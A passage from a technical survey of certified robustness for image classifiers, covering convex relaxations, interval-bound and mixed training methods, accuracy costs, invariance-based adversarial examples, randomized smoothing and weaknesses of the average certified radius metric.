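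Multi-neuron relaxations bound several units or inputs jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that one of the simplest gives exactly 1 for this network. They also prove that no fixed convex relaxation is exact for every network. In their example, a layer's possible outputs form a triangle with two long spikes, one along each axis. Any convex set that contains this shape also contains the point (1, 1) between the spikes, which the layer cannot produce. The next layers compute a quantity that is 0 at that point and at least 1 for every output the layer can produce, so the lower bound is too low by at least 1. Scaling up the final weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

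A network with loose bounds may have an equivalent with exact ones. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that for any network and any one input region, adding layers that clip the output to its true range makes a multi-neuron relaxation exact without changing the function on that region. They contrast this with the failure of simpler relaxations on max(x, y), but that result, from Baader and colleagues, is about exact bounds on every region. On a single region, clipping works even for IBP. For example, IBP gives an upper bound of 2 for the max(x, y) network. Replacing the output z with 1 − ReLU(1 − z) lowers the bound to exactly 1 without changing the function, because z never exceeds 1.

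Clipping improves a certificate without making the network more robust. It is impractical because it requires knowing the true range in advance, and that range differs for each training image's region. But it shows that part of the gap depends on how a network computes a function, and training can reduce that part harmlessly. Training does harm when no network that computes the same function has tight enough bounds, because it can then lower the bound only by changing the function.

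Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations to avoid some of these restrictions, but leave practical algorithms to future work. PGPE could in principle train networks with these relaxations because it needs no gradients, but it currently requires too much computation for all but small networks.

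## What certification costs in accuracy, and why leading methods mix in attacks

Networks trained on interval bounds are easy to certify, but they misclassify far more unaltered images than other networks. Melis and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to certification by comparing pairs of networks with the same architecture. In each pair, the teacher had only adversarial training, while the student learned from both the teacher and IBP bounds, through a method called AD-CERT. The table gives their standard accuracy, their attacked accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly after AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks) and the student's certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

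| Images and radius | Standard accuracy, teacher → student | Attacked accuracy, teacher → student | Certified accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% → 99.25% | 98.97% → 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% → 98.85% | 93.83% → 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% → 79.21% | 72.41% → 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% → 53.69% | 41.99% → 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% → 40.06% | 33.16% → 31.14% | 28.19% |

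Certified training lowers accuracy slightly on digits and much more on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's standard accuracy is almost 20 points below its teacher's, and its accuracy under attack is about 5 points lower. But its certified accuracy is 35.84%, while Melis and colleagues list every teacher's as about 0.

### What the teacher's zero means

The "about 0" comes from the first ten test images for each teacher. The verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each image and certified none. At 8/255, attacks defeat the teacher on 58% of all test images, so even a perfect verifier could perhaps have certified only four of those ten.

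De Palma ran a larger check on similar teachers, using 500 images and up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet it certified 17.4%, so "about 0" may be much too low there, though the teachers and verifier settings differed. All these figures include only the images a verifier could certify in the time allowed, and the networks may be robust on many more.

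A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified and its attacked accuracy. At 8/255, that is between 35.84% and 36.69% for the student, and between about 0 and 41.99% for the teacher. If the teacher's true figure is close to 42%, certification lowered robust accuracy by about 5 points. If it is below 35%, the student is more robust. The developer therefore gives up standard accuracy partly for knowledge of how robust the network is, whether or not the network became more robust.

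On MNIST at 0.3, the student's certified accuracy (93.98%) is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack (93.83%), so the student withstands the worst case on more of these test images.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the choice of teacher. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues chose the teacher that led to the best student, and the loss was 20 points. Another teacher had a standard accuracy of 78.95% and its student had 53.49%, a loss of 25 points. Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that retrains certified methods under common settings, reports 91.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At 8/255, then, protecting the network against attacks lowers standard accuracy by about 18 points, and making it certifiable lowers it by about 20 more.

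### Bounds over a smaller box

Training on IBP bounds alone reduces accuracy even more. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it gives 67.49% standard and 55.99% certified accuracy, compared with 79.21% and 65.08% for AD-CERT. AD-CERT does better on both measures, so much of the standard accuracy that IBP training gives up brings no gain in certified accuracy. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) attribute this to over-regularization, meaning that loose bounds make training restrict the weights more than robustness requires.

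Their method, SABR, first runs an attack to find an altered image with a high loss. It then places a small box at or near that image, inside the permitted region, and computes IBP bounds over that box only. A ratio λ sets the size of the box. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, λ was 0.05. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the box filled less than one part in 10^3,900 of the permitted region's volume. The bound holds only inside the box, so it is not sound for the whole region.

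Shrinking the box tightens the bounds more than proportionally. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit is centred at −1. If the radius is 0.5, the input stays negative and the output is exactly 0. If the radius is 1.5, the output interval is [0, 0.5], and if it is 3, the interval is [0, 2]. Doubling the radius from 1.5 to 3 makes the output interval four times as wide. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows faster than the input width when negative centres are more likely than positive centres of the same size. They also found more inactive than active units in trained networks.

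They also compared the direction in which each training loss moves the weights with the direction that reduces the ordinary loss. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, IBP scored 0.56 and SABR 0.81. IBP therefore worked against standard accuracy more than SABR did.

### Weighted mixtures of attacks and bounds

Another approach keeps the full region but gives the bound less weight. A method called MTL-IBP minimizes

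(1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss,

where α lies between 0 and 1. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) also describes CC-IBP, which mixes the correct class's leads over the other classes first and then applies cross-entropy to the result. Both are expressive losses. As α rises from 0 to 1, such a loss increases continuously from the attack loss to the sound bound. SABR is expressive too, with λ in the role of α.

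Suppose that, with two classes, the correct class leads by 1 under an attack and trails by 0.5 in the true worst case, while IBP proves only that it never trails by more than 9. The cross-entropy losses are 0.31 for the attack, 0.97 for the true worst case and 9.00 for IBP. With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.99 × 0.31 + 0.01 × 9.00, or about 0.40. This is less than half the true worst-case loss, so the MTL-IBP loss is not an upper bound on it. A low average MTL-IBP loss therefore doesn't limit the share of images without a certificate, as a low average IBP loss would.

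A short calculation shows what the mixture rewards. Let f be a network's true worst-case loss, g the amount by which the IBP loss exceeds it, and a the amount by which the attack loss falls short of it. The MTL-IBP loss is then

(1 − α)(f − a) + α(f + g) = f + αg − (1 − α)a.

In pure IBP training, the gap g counts as much as the true loss. With α = 0.01, it counts only a hundredth as much, so giving up accuracy for a smaller gap rarely lowers the training loss. The drawback is that the last term lowers the loss when the attack misses more, as in adversarial training.

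The best weight on the bound, α, depends on the radius. Melis and colleagues set α to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and to 0.5 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, they found that lowering α steadily raised standard accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once α was too low.

### Learning from an uncertified teacher

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. AD-CERT keeps the IBP loss from the mixture but replaces the attack loss with a KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image and the student's probabilities for the attacked one. This divergence is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

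With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for that lead. If the teacher gives the correct class 90% and another class 5%, the ideal lead over that class is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

De Palma's method, CC-DIST, trains with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between the teacher's and student's activations just before the last layer. In six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the penalty raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

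It is less clear whether CC-DIST or AD-CERT is the better distillation method. When Melis and colleagues trained both in their own setup at 2/255, CC-DIST reached 59.80% certified accuracy and AD-CERT reached 65.20%. But De Palma's own CC-DIST network reached 64.60%, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could reduce the difference.

### Proving robustness after training

None of these losses is a sound bound, so the certificate depends on the verifier. The verifier Melis and colleagues used skips images that the network misclassifies or for which AutoAttack finds a successful attack. For the rest, it tries IBP, then tighter linear bounds, and finally branch and bound.

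Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU unit and computes separate bounds for positive and negative inputs to that unit. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds are tighter. The method keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. An image counts as certified only if the proof covers the whole permitted region, even if the training loss covered only a small part of it.

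Mixed training would be much less useful without precise verifiers. Müller and colleagues trained networks with many values of λ and certified each one with IBP, linear bounds, and branch and bound. As λ fell from 1, the certified accuracy measured with IBP dropped quickly, even though the training used IBP. The certified accuracy measured with branch and bound rose at first, because the networks were more accurate, and fell only when λ became too small.

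The proofs also take far more computation than training. Certifying AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 took about 73 hours, while training it took about 7. The training loss is a poor guide to which version of a network will certify best, so Melis and colleagues average the weights over part of training instead of picking the version with the lowest loss.

### How much the newer methods gain

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10.

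| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the IBP network's standard accuracy is 21 points below that of AD-CERT's teacher, while the AD-CERT student's is only 9 points below. The newer methods leave more uncertainty about robustness. In *CTBENCH*, attacked accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by 0.11 points for the IBP network and by 3.28 points for MTL-IBP. But MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is still far above IBP's attacked accuracy, so the MTL-IBP network is certainly more robust on these images.

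At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.56 points above IBP's. Over three runs each, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% with a spread of 0.15 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90 points, larger than the gap between AD-CERT and IBP. AD-CERT's gain in standard accuracy, about 5 points, is clearer.

Better tuning of the older methods reduces their disadvantage further. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao, Balauca and Vechev raised IBP's certified accuracy from a published 93.10% to 93.80%. The best newer method's lead shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 points.

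Kaulen and colleagues object to any comparison of single networks, because each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. They ran IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP 300 times each on every benchmark and combined the fronts.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed only modestly. IBP and CROWN-IBP did best where standard accuracy was higher, and SABR and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy was higher. The older methods benefited from more weight on the ordinary loss than earlier studies had used. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP reached the combined front, and tuning made their advantage in standard accuracy larger than earlier papers had reported. The newer methods therefore improve on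 the older ones at small radii, but only slightly at large ones. The study did not include CC-DIST or AD-CERT.

Many published figures are also too optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings using results on the test images, as De Palma acknowledges doing. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. The fronts were worse throughout than those tuned on the test images, although training on fewer images may explain some of the difference. Each certificate is still valid for its own image, but the share of certified images overstates what to expect on new ones, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods deserve little weight.

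The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 comes from SortNet, a different kind of network introduced in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). Its architecture prevents any class's score from changing by more than the largest change to any input value. An attacker who can change each input value by at most ε can therefore lower the correct class's score by at most ε and raise another's by at most ε, so no such attack can succeed if the correct class leads by more than 2ε.

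SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% exceeds the AD-CERT student's attacked accuracy of 36.69%, so SortNet is more robust on these images. The AD-CERT teacher, with an attacked accuracy of 41.99%, can be at most 1.6 points more robust than SortNet. The plateau near 36% is therefore not a general limit on what can be certified, though De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet does much worse than the mixed methods.

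### What training on bounds does inside the network

Mao, Müller and colleagues measure over-regularization using propagation tightness, which is the width of the narrowest correct output interval divided by the width of the interval IBP computes, for very small changes to the input. It is 1 when IBP is exact and low in untrained networks. In a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units and random weights, IBP's intervals are on average about 18 times as wide as necessary, and this factor grows exponentially with depth.

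On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a small convolutional network had a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training. The IBP network reached a certified accuracy of 51.3%, while IBP-R, which adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training, reached 62.0% with a tightness of only 0.033. The restrictions that make interval bounds nearly exact therefore reduce certified accuracy at this radius. At 8/255, IBP did better, with 31.0% at a tightness of 0.977, compared with 27.9% at 0.124 for IBP-R. With SABR, tightness depended mainly on the size of the small box and much less on the full radius, which helps explain how the method avoids restricting the weights too much.

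IBP training also switches off many neurons. A ReLU unit whose input stays negative outputs 0 across the region, so it adds no width to later intervals. In networks that Müller and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an unaltered image activated 26.2% of the units after IBP training, 35.9% after SABR and 36.5% after adversarial training.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev found evidence that IBP's low accuracy isn't simply due to its unused units. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP left fewer units active than IBP did, yet it had higher standard and certified accuracy. At 0.3, MTL-IBP kept more units active than IBP. They suggest that accuracy depends on whether training can preserve the units needed for the task, and on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius every certified method had difficulty doing so.

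Certified training also makes the network behave more smoothly around each image. Müller and colleagues found that 1.18% of units were unstable across the permitted region after IBP training, 3.67% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. They used IBP to find the unstable units, which probably exaggerates the last figure. Mao, Balauca and Vechev instead counted the units that switched on or off among 50 random alterations of an image, which can only undercount. Certified networks still had the fewest switching units. On MNIST at 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many as a strong form of adversarial training.

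With fewer unstable units, branch and bound has fewer cases to check. The network is also closer to linear around each image, so gradient-based attacks are less likely to miss a weakness. This helps explain why attacked and certified accuracy are almost equal for IBP networks. It also limits the risk that training on a mixed loss produces weaknesses that attacks miss, because the IBP term steers training towards networks whose weaknesses attacks can find.

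Networks trained with different certified methods tend to fail certification on the same images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared six networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3. If the failures were independent, almost no image would fail on all six networks, and about 6,816 would be certified on all six. In fact, 452 failed on all six and 9,180 were certified on all six. All six methods use IBP in some form, so the shared failures could reflect its limits as well as unusual digits. The pattern also appeared with other verifiers, architectures and datasets. Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest that some images are intrinsically harder to certify and that training on easier images first might help.

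## When the certified quantity is not the quantity wanted

A specification based on a perturbation radius leaves out some changes that people would ignore, such as shifting a digit sideways. It can also require wrong answers, because some changes within the radius alter what the image shows.

### Changes that a network should notice

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the true label. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a small change to the image gives it a new true label, but the network keeps its old answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such images from MNIST digits and tested them on a network by Zhang and colleagues that had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4.

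To alter a digit automatically, they slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized training images of a different digit and picked the version closest to the original. They then moved each pixel of the original towards that version by at most 0.4. One author also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

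| Changes of up to 0.4 per pixel | Images | Changes that succeeded with people | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 100 | 37% | 63% |
| By hand | 50 | 88% | 12% |

The last two columns mirror each other because the network rarely changed its answer. It kept the original label on 96% of the automated images. (The paper's introduction gives the 63% as 60%.)

A certificate makes these mistakes unavoidable. A network with a certificate for an image of a 3 must answer 3 for every image within the radius, including any that people read as a 5. The 12% therefore mostly reflects how well the author edited the digits, and any other network with certificates for the same digits would do about as badly.

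An ordinary network, with no constraint against changing its answer, did better. On the automatically generated images that people relabelled, its labels matched theirs for 33% of images at a radius of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network adversarially trained at a radius of 0.3 matched none of the human labels at that radius.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way for a classifier to become this rigid. The classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the threshold, and the classifier is very robust. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.4 to a 1 and dim the original stroke to 0.6. People then see a 4, while thresholding still produces the same black-and-white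 1.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how training can learn the wrong features. In a simplified version, each input is two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 99% of the collected data but is almost unrelated to it in the wider world.

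At a radius of 0.6, a classifier that uses the first number has a certified accuracy of zero, because an attacker can always flip that number's sign, while a classifier that uses the second number has 99%. Maximizing certified accuracy at this radius therefore selects the second classifier, even though it ignores the number that defines the label. At a radius of 0.4, the first classifier would be selected instead, with a certified accuracy of 100%.

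### Why no distance gets every image right

A perturbation radius depends on how we measure distance between images. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They call any failure of this condition distance-oracle misalignment, where the oracle is the source of true labels, in practice people. Distance measured by the largest change to any pixel is misaligned, because shifting a digit sideways changes some pixels by almost 1 without changing its label, while changes of 0.4 can turn one digit into another.

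Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a particular image a new label. If the distance is misaligned at that image, some images with the same label lie further away than ε*. A radius of up to ε* does not protect them, and a larger radius forces the network to misclassify some images.

A better distance might seem to be the answer, but their Lemma 4 proves that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof has two directions:

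1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Take one labelled image of each class, and give any new image the label of the nearest one. The example from its own class is always closer than the others, so the label is always right. For digits, ten labelled images would be enough.
2. Suppose someone has a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

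Developers who could write down the ideal distance would therefore not need to train a classifier. However, the lemma assumes a perfect distance, and alignment is a strict requirement, since any two 3s must be closer together than any 3 and any 8. Developers can still use an imperfect distance with a radius below ε* for every image. The specification then rules out only real mistakes, though it doesn't cover all of them.

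### How far the problem extends to small radii

One reply is that 0.4 is a very large radius and MNIST is an unusually simple dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues used a radius of 0.1, which lets an attacker add only strokes of brightness 0.1. Such strokes are probably too faint to turn one digit into another, and Tramèr and colleagues did not demonstrate such a change within that radius.

Their evidence on small radii is indirect. They trained networks against attacks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the images altered by 0.3 or 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the networks agreed with people. Even networks trained for robustness below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. A certificate at 0.1 can therefore be correct for every image it covers, while the training behind it makes the network less responsive to larger, meaningful changes.

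*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) supports the use of small radii. In four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, images from different classes were more than twice the usual attack radius apart, except for a few badly labelled or noisy ones. Some classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on all the remaining images. But the paper measured distances only between images in the datasets, which did not include the altered digits. Wide separation also lets a network become too robust without losing test accuracy, since no test image lies in the space between the classes.

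The usual radius for photographs is closer than the one for digits to the size of change that can alter what people see in an image. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which changes of 25/255, about three times the common radius of 8/255, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. In the larger photographs of ImageNet, a patterned change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also one of the dataset's classes.

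*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also failed to classify many of the altered CIFAR-10 images that its best network got wrong. That network's accuracy under attack was 73.71%. Whether people can't recognize an altered image or see a different class in it, the specification requires an answer they would not give, so a perfect score is the wrong goal on this dataset. Certified networks at 8/255 reach only about 36% to 40%, so most of their failures probably have other causes.

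Better training data helps somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) states that no known method improved resistance to these changes while preserving ordinary robustness.

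### Randomized smoothing

Interval bounds and relaxations need access to every layer and become impractical for very large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a different classifier. Given an image, this classifier makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the class that the original network chooses most often.

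Let p_A be the probability that the network chooses the most likely class, A, on a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is then the same for every input within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, the radius is zero if p_A is 50%, 0.64 if it is 90%, and 1.16 if it is 99%.

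The formula comes from the case where the network answers A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other. Moving the image a distance r towards the boundary moves all its noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. The probability of A falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this is the worst case, so no other network with the same p_A can lose its majority for A at a smaller distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives a more general formula that also uses the probability of the second most likely class, while the simpler one assumes that all answers other than A are a single class.

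Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. The usual procedure draws 100,000 noisy copies of the input and uses a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With that many copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if the network classifies every copy the same way. The sampling is also slow, which *RRISE* (2026) describes as an obstacle when answers are needed quickly.

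### Why smoothing hurts some classes more

The guarantee from randomized smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier, which can be much less accurate than the original network. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) shows that smoothing shrinks some decision regions, the sets of inputs that receive a given label.

Suppose one class fills a ball of radius 1 and another class fills the space outside it. In d dimensions, the noise typically moves an input by about σ√d. Once this distance exceeds 1, most noisy copies land outside the ball, even when the input is at its centre, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the first class. This happens at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50. Real decision regions may be unbounded, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that narrow cones, which extend forever in one direction, also shrink back from their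 tips when σ is large enough.

They then trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and smoothed the networks with the same amount of noise. The table gives the accuracy on the worst and best classes, and the mean certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
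| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The mean radius on correct images keeps growing as the classifier gets worse. In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.00. An ordinary network without noise had accuracies between 78% and 96% across classes, so the gap between the best and worst classes grew from 18 points to about 50.

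Shrinking regions may not explain all of this. Noise hides fine detail, and recognizing cats may depend on that detail more than recognizing ships does. *GF-Score* (2026) found that cats were the least robust class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models under a different robustness score.

Training on noisy images reduces the damage because it enlarges the regions of compact classes. Without this training, smoothing at σ = 0.12 resulted in 0% accuracy on the worst class and 100% on the best. But at high noise, the regions of some compact classes can grow too large and crowd out others. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image instead of one helped the worst class a little, but using 50 reduced its accuracy at σ = 0.50 to 0%.

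Certified accuracy can hide the same inequality. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* that a smoothed network at σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 23.4% at a radius of 1.0, but only 2% on its worst class. They retrained networks with more weight on the confusions between classes that contribute most to the worst-class error. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, this raised the worst class from 32% to 42%, while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, the worst class improved only from 2% to 4%, a difference of one image out of the 50 tested per class.

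### Average certified radius as a score

Researchers often rank smoothing methods by average certified radius, the quantity in the last column of the table above. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can score arbitrarily high. For such a classifier, p_A is exactly 1, so only the number of noisy copies limits its radius. If it always predicts the most common of K classes, at least 1/K of the images get this maximum radius, so the average grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

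Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 50 noisy copies of each image. With a 0.1% chance of error, 50 identical answers show only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/50), or 87.1%, which gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.871) = 1.13. A classifier that always predicts the same class gets this radius on half of the images and zero on the rest, so its score, the average radius, is 0.565. A second classifier has p_A = 90% for the correct class on every image. Its smoothed version is always right, but its score is only 0.544.

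Which classifier scores higher depends on the number of copies. With 100 copies, the accurate classifier leads by 0.756 to 0.750. With 200, the constant classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead at larger numbers. With 100,000, the constant classifier scores about 1.9, while the accurate one can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The growth is unlimited but slow, so the theorem alone doesn't show that constant classifiers outscore trained networks in practice. On CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes and 100,000 copies, a constant classifier scores a tenth of 3.8σ. At σ = 1.00 this is 0.38, below the 0.50 of Mohapatra and colleagues' trained network. At σ = 3.00 it is 1.14, more than three times their network's 0.32.

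A subtler problem affects useful classifiers too. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% on one image adds about 0.7 to its radius, as much as raising p_A from zero to 76% on another. The radius stays at zero until p_A passes 50%. The score therefore rewards perfecting easy images but does not rise with small improvements on hard ones.

Training methods don't maximize average certified radius directly, because it depends on counting and so has no useful gradient. But researchers have used it to choose between methods, which creates the pressure Goodhart's law describes. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customized a model and claimed a new best result. Eight reported average certified radius, and seven based their claim on it alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius.

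Sun and colleagues measured how methods treat easy and hard images by comparing the average size of the training gradients from each group. An image is easy here if its p_A is above 50%. All results are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Gradient size, easy ÷ hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.78 |
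| SmoothMix | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 0.76 | 4.28 |

Plain noise training gives hard images about twice the weight of easy ones, whereas CAT-RS gives easy images more than four times the weight of hard ones. The ratio doesn't rise steadily with the score, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the distribution of p_A is also consistent with this shift toward easy images, since all the newer methods left more images with a p_A close to zero than plain noise training did.

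Sun and colleagues then deliberately exploited the score. Partway through training, they discarded every image whose p_A was below 40% or 50%. They drew the easier remaining images more often and searched for noise that made the network fail on them. The resulting networks set records on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, scoring 0.844 at σ = 1.0 against 0.815 for CAT-RS, although training had discarded 42% of the images. On ImageNet, the approach set no record but achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier gains over plain noise training.

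Discarding images was only part of the recipe. At σ = 1.0, discarding alone raised the score from 0.534 to 0.665 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 51.5% to 46.8%. At σ = 0.5, it raised the score with almost no loss of accuracy. The full recipe lowered accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 68.7% to 59.3%, and most of that loss came from the search for difficult noise.

A higher score can still reflect real improvement. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.75, the full recipe certified 23.0% of images, compared with 4.8% for plain noise training. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. They object to an average that hides lower accuracy at small radii, and recommend reporting certified accuracy at every radius or the whole distribution of p_A. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses the average, to estimate how much radius is lost with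 fewer noisy copies. This use is safer because it compares a classifier only with itself.

Certified accuracy is harder to inflate, but constant classifiers can do well on it too. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) chose it, arguing that a classifier that always predicts the majority class can't score highly unless it is also correct. But if 90% of network traffic is harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" has a certified accuracy of 90%. Even on CIFAR-10, a constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius up to the cap, while plain noise training reached only 2.3% at σ = 1.0 and a radius of 2.5. Reporting certified accuracy for each class would expose a constant classifier.

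### From certified robustness to security

All these scores use test images with known labels. A deployed classifier receives inputs whose true labels nobody has checked, and an attacker may already have altered some of them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security in this setting. A certificate shows that no input within a certain distance gets a different answer, but not that the present answer is right. If an attacker has already pushed an image well into the wrong class, the altered image can have its own certificate.

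The certificate still helps if developers know how far an attacker can move an input. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and an input arrives with a certified radius of 0.6. The original input lies within that radius and gets the same answer, so the attacker can't have changed the result. If the certified radius is 0.3, or nobody knows the attacker's limit, the certificate doesn't rule out a successful attack. Whether or not it rules one out, the classifier may have been wrong about the original input.

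The certificate may also use a different measure of distance from the one that limits the attacker. In d dimensions, a certificate with Euclidean radius r allows every input value to change at once by at most r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers only about 2.3/255 per value, and covering 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. At 1.75, the record networks of Sun and colleagues certify about 23% of test images, compared with about 35% for interval bounds at 8/255. The Euclidean certificate also covers large changes to a few pixels, which the interval certificate does not. In the intrusion detection work, an attacker who changes every feature by 0.05 can move an input by 0.19 to 0.26, which is further than the radii of 0.05 and 0.15 at which the paper reports certified accuracy. Neither kind of certificate usually covers rotations and shifts of an image.

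Cullen and colleagues add that publishing certificates can help attackers, because they can skip the region within the certified radius when searching for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

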